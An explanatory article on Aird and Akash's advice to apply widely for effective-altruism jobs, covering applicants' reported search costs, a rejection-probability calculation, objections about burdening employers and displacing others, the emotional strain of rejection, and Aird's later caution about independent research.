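Aird and Akash (2022) point out in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* that the first form for a job or grant often takes 30 to 120 minutes, and that people can easily spend that long deciding whether to fill it in. At that point they are only choosing whether to do the next stage. Most applicants never receive an offer, so careful thought about whether to accept one is usually wasted. People are also bad at predicting which offers they will get.

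Even an unsuccessful application can be useful, because a work test shows the applicant what the job involves and whether they enjoy it, and employers sometimes recommend people they reject or contact them later about another role. So Aird and Akash think applying widely is usually a better test of fit than reading, short courses or independent projects, which they would do only in the time left over.

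They suggest about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about five for people who don't plan to leave their job. They call these numbers "pretty made up" and based on what Aird himself did, but think fifty would probably be too many. They are more confident in the procedure. They say applicants should quickly judge whether an opportunity is probably among the best 20, or the best five, they will see that year, based on how much they might want it, how good it would be, their chances and the length of the process. If it probably is, applicants should apply, and think harder only when they face a work test lasting many hours or an offer.

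The authors still recommend thinking about what kind of work to look for and which skills to build. Reading closely about a few jobs can help. Some employers outside the movement have unstated criteria that applicants need to work out. But a missing qualification or an awkward start date is a poor reason not to apply, because employers may adjust the role or wait.

A commenter who had taken part in many hiring rounds, including at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of this. People who reached the final stage often said they had applied only because a friend told them to. The commenter regularly searched records of past applicants to fill other jobs, and had helped one rejected candidate get a think tank role that soon led to a very influential position in the White House. Open Philanthropy had also hired people it had previously rejected.

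### How many applications it takes

In a comment under the post, Aird describes his own search in 2019, when he was still teaching. He applied for about 20 very different roles and received two offers. Both were for jobs he had not expected to suit him and would have skipped if he had applied only where he felt sure. One employer changed what it was looking for so it could hire him. On reflection, he found he would be happy with either job, and the one he took helped him move towards the work he had first wanted.

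Aird missed out on one job partly because he reached the end of the selection process around July but was unwilling to leave his existing job before the end of the year. A related organisation, with some of the same people on its hiring committee, then invited him to apply for a similar role with a later start, which led to one of his two offers. Some organisations that had quickly rejected him later asked him to apply for more senior jobs.

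Aird has given different counts of these applications. His 2020 figure of about 30 is probably better, because he gave it much closer to the events. Other people's searches were hard too. *Applying to EA orgs?* (Farestvedt and Williamson, 2025) reports that one of its two writers applied to 16 organisations despite having held four part-time roles in the movement. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a public question session in July 2025, a contributor called Dee described changing jobs in mid-career about two years earlier.

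| Applicant | Applications | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2019 | about 20 or 30 | not stated | two offers |
| Melchin, 2018 | about 7 | not stated | four final stages, no job |
| Dee, around 2023 | more than 20 | about 100 hours over five months | one job |
| One of Farestvedt and Williamson | 16 organisations | more than 100 hours | one job |

These four people chose to write about their searches, so they are not a representative sample, and some of the roles were not in research. But the hours they reported are a useful check on the advice. Filling in 20 first forms at 30 to 120 minutes each would take 10 to 40 hours. The two applicants who gave a total spent at least 100 hours, or very roughly five or six hours per application, because later stages take much longer.

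A single late stage of a job application can take most of a working week. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* records 32 hours spent on a job at the Global Priorities Institute that ended without an offer after an in-person trial. The same applicant spent 15 hours on another process before deciding not to do the final test. Application forms can also take longer than employers estimate. In *amber dawn's shortform*, amber dawn reports seeing estimates of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, but says that anything requiring fresh writing will take at least an hour. A commenter on Aird and Akash's post saved a lot of time by keeping all past answers in one document and reusing them.

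Melchin came to think that seven applications in a year was far too few for anyone who wanted a job. At the time, she had tried to find meaning in each result and wondered whether something was seriously wrong with her. Aird told her that seven unsuccessful applications to EA organisations were not even moderate evidence of poor prospects.

A calculation supports him. Suppose that each application has a one in 15 chance of an offer, which was Aird's rate in 2019 if he made 30 applications, and that the results are independent. The chance of no offer is then about 62% after seven applications, 25% after 20 and 13% after 30. Aird was clearly employable, since he received four offers from about 11 applications to EA organisations the following year, but at his 2019 rate he would probably have received none from seven. Real results are not fully independent, because the same weakness can count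 against someone everywhere, so a long run of early rejections for one kind of role is some evidence of such a weakness.

How far an applicant gets also matters. Dee learned most from rejections late in the process, and suggested changing direction or giving up after about 100 hours without progress or any encouraging sign, though the right number would vary by person. Melchin reached four final stages, which was a good sign by that standard. When a reader reported six rejections from one company, Aird advised him to try many other employers and types of role, and to worry less about annoying the recruiters.

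### What wide applications cost other people

One commenter objected that if everyone applied freely, employers would have less time for the best candidates and would mistakenly reject some good ones. The commenter wanted applicants to do at least 15 minutes of research first, and not to apply if they almost certainly couldn't accept the job for a reason the employer wouldn't see.

Aird agreed about the basic research, at least for people who knew little about the employer. But he thought warnings about wasting evaluators' time would mislead far more people than they helped. A clearly bad application takes very little time to reject. He and Akash guessed that employers would welcome applications from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and at least a 10% chance of accepting an offer.

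If the two chances are independent, about one in 500 such applicants (0.2%) would be a great hire who accepts. The authors say a two-hour work test takes about 10 minutes to mark, and at that rate the employer would spend about 83 hours on all 500. Those two weeks of staff time may be worthwhile to find an excellent researcher. The applicants would together spend much more time, between 250 and 1,000 hours on the first forms and another 1,000 if they all took the test. These are the least promising applicants the authors had in mind, so a real pool should do better. Still, the fact that an employer wants more applications does not show that applying is a good use of each applicant's time.

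Another commenter worried about taking a job from someone better. After about 12 years of charity work, the commenter was financially secure and expected to stay committed without a job in the movement. The runner-up might need the salary or the company of colleagues, and might otherwise give up on doing good. In AI safety, the runner-up might even go to a company that makes AI more powerful.

Aird replied that the first choice is often expected to be much better than the second, and that people who narrowly miss one offer often get another at around the same time. He had seen employers hire nobody when no applicant was good enough, and hire an extra person when two were. He admitted that selection is imperfect but thought it far more reliable than guesswork. The commenter was only partly reassured, because they had once had to choose between two or three candidates who seemed equally good.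 They still revised their rule to say that even people at average risk of burning out or running out of money should probably just apply. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who are unusually secure, and they can prioritize jobs that few others want or could do.

### The strain on applicants

A third commenter disliked disappointing people and feared that this would keep them in a selection process too long. Aird answered that employers are often happy to take the chance that a candidate will withdraw. Even a 75% chance of withdrawal only divides the expected value of the application by four. He did not expect this argument to remove the feeling.

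Rejection can do more serious harm. Melchin writes that she cried every week for more than two years because she was so unhappy about her employment. Her misery ended almost overnight when she began an entry-level job as a data analyst in the British civil service in January 2020. In the first year of her search, she had applied only to EA organisations, which she thought had left her without useful skills to fall back on. Her case supports applying more, and even more strongly supports applying to a wider range of employers.

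In the July 2025 session, one applicant who had already done about four work tests said a seven-hour paid test had put them off a job they were excited about. Dee had broadly followed Aird's advice, burned out halfway through, and then volunteered at several organisations while choosing applications more carefully.

Aird responded that he had told people not to think for too long about quick applications, not merely to "just apply". He said this works best alongside rules of thumb for choosing what to apply for, and other ways of building career capital, such as courses. He expected that some people had gone too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but still believed the post had been a useful nudge overall. The suggested totals of 20 and five are probably a better safeguard than the word "usually" in the title. One reader who had been ready to disagree changed their mind on seeing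 them.

### Why independent research became the backup

By June 2022, Aird had advised more than 200 people and had become more cautious about working alone. He still thought it was sometimes worth trying independent research and sharing the results for feedback, but he warned that people who work entirely alone are often less happy and productive, and learn more slowly. He expected most people to do better with a mentor, or at least with regular feedback and an "accountability buddy" who checks on their progress. He thought it would often be best to apply for jobs and training programmes and treat independent research only as a backup.

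A beginner who spends three unhappy months on a project alone may dislike isolation or lack guidance, and could still enjoy research in a team. Aird suggested looking through his directory of questions and asking potential mentors which topics they would like to supervise.

He also directed readers to his nearly four-hour podcast interview from 2022, in which he tried to gather the advice that people like them most often wanted. According to Rethink Priorities, he discussed whether people who want to do impactful research should stay in academia, and how to start looking for roles at research organisations with the same aim.

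Good supervision was scarce, however. In his 2021 series on improving the supply of researchers, Aird observed that the movement had many people who could do research or learn to, many important questions and many funders willing to pay. Together these were producing good research and new researchers, but more slowly than he wanted. In MichaelA's quick takes that May, he suggested that one reason was that some organisations had more money than they could spend on research, because hiring and training new people took so much of their senior staff's time.

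Aird thought research assistants might ease this problem, since the researcher they help can manage them and employers may not need to screen them as carefully. Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute said he and his colleagues would have only occasional work for one. Another user, EdoArad, proposed a non-profit that would employ and train assistants and share them among several organisations. Aird thought the idea deserved at least a couple of hours of serious thought. He then learned that BERI, a non-profit that supports researchers working on existential risk, was already recruiting assistants for Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg at FHI. Daniel Eth, a senior research scholar at FHI, had told Aird he would value a competent assistant if someone else handled the arrangements.
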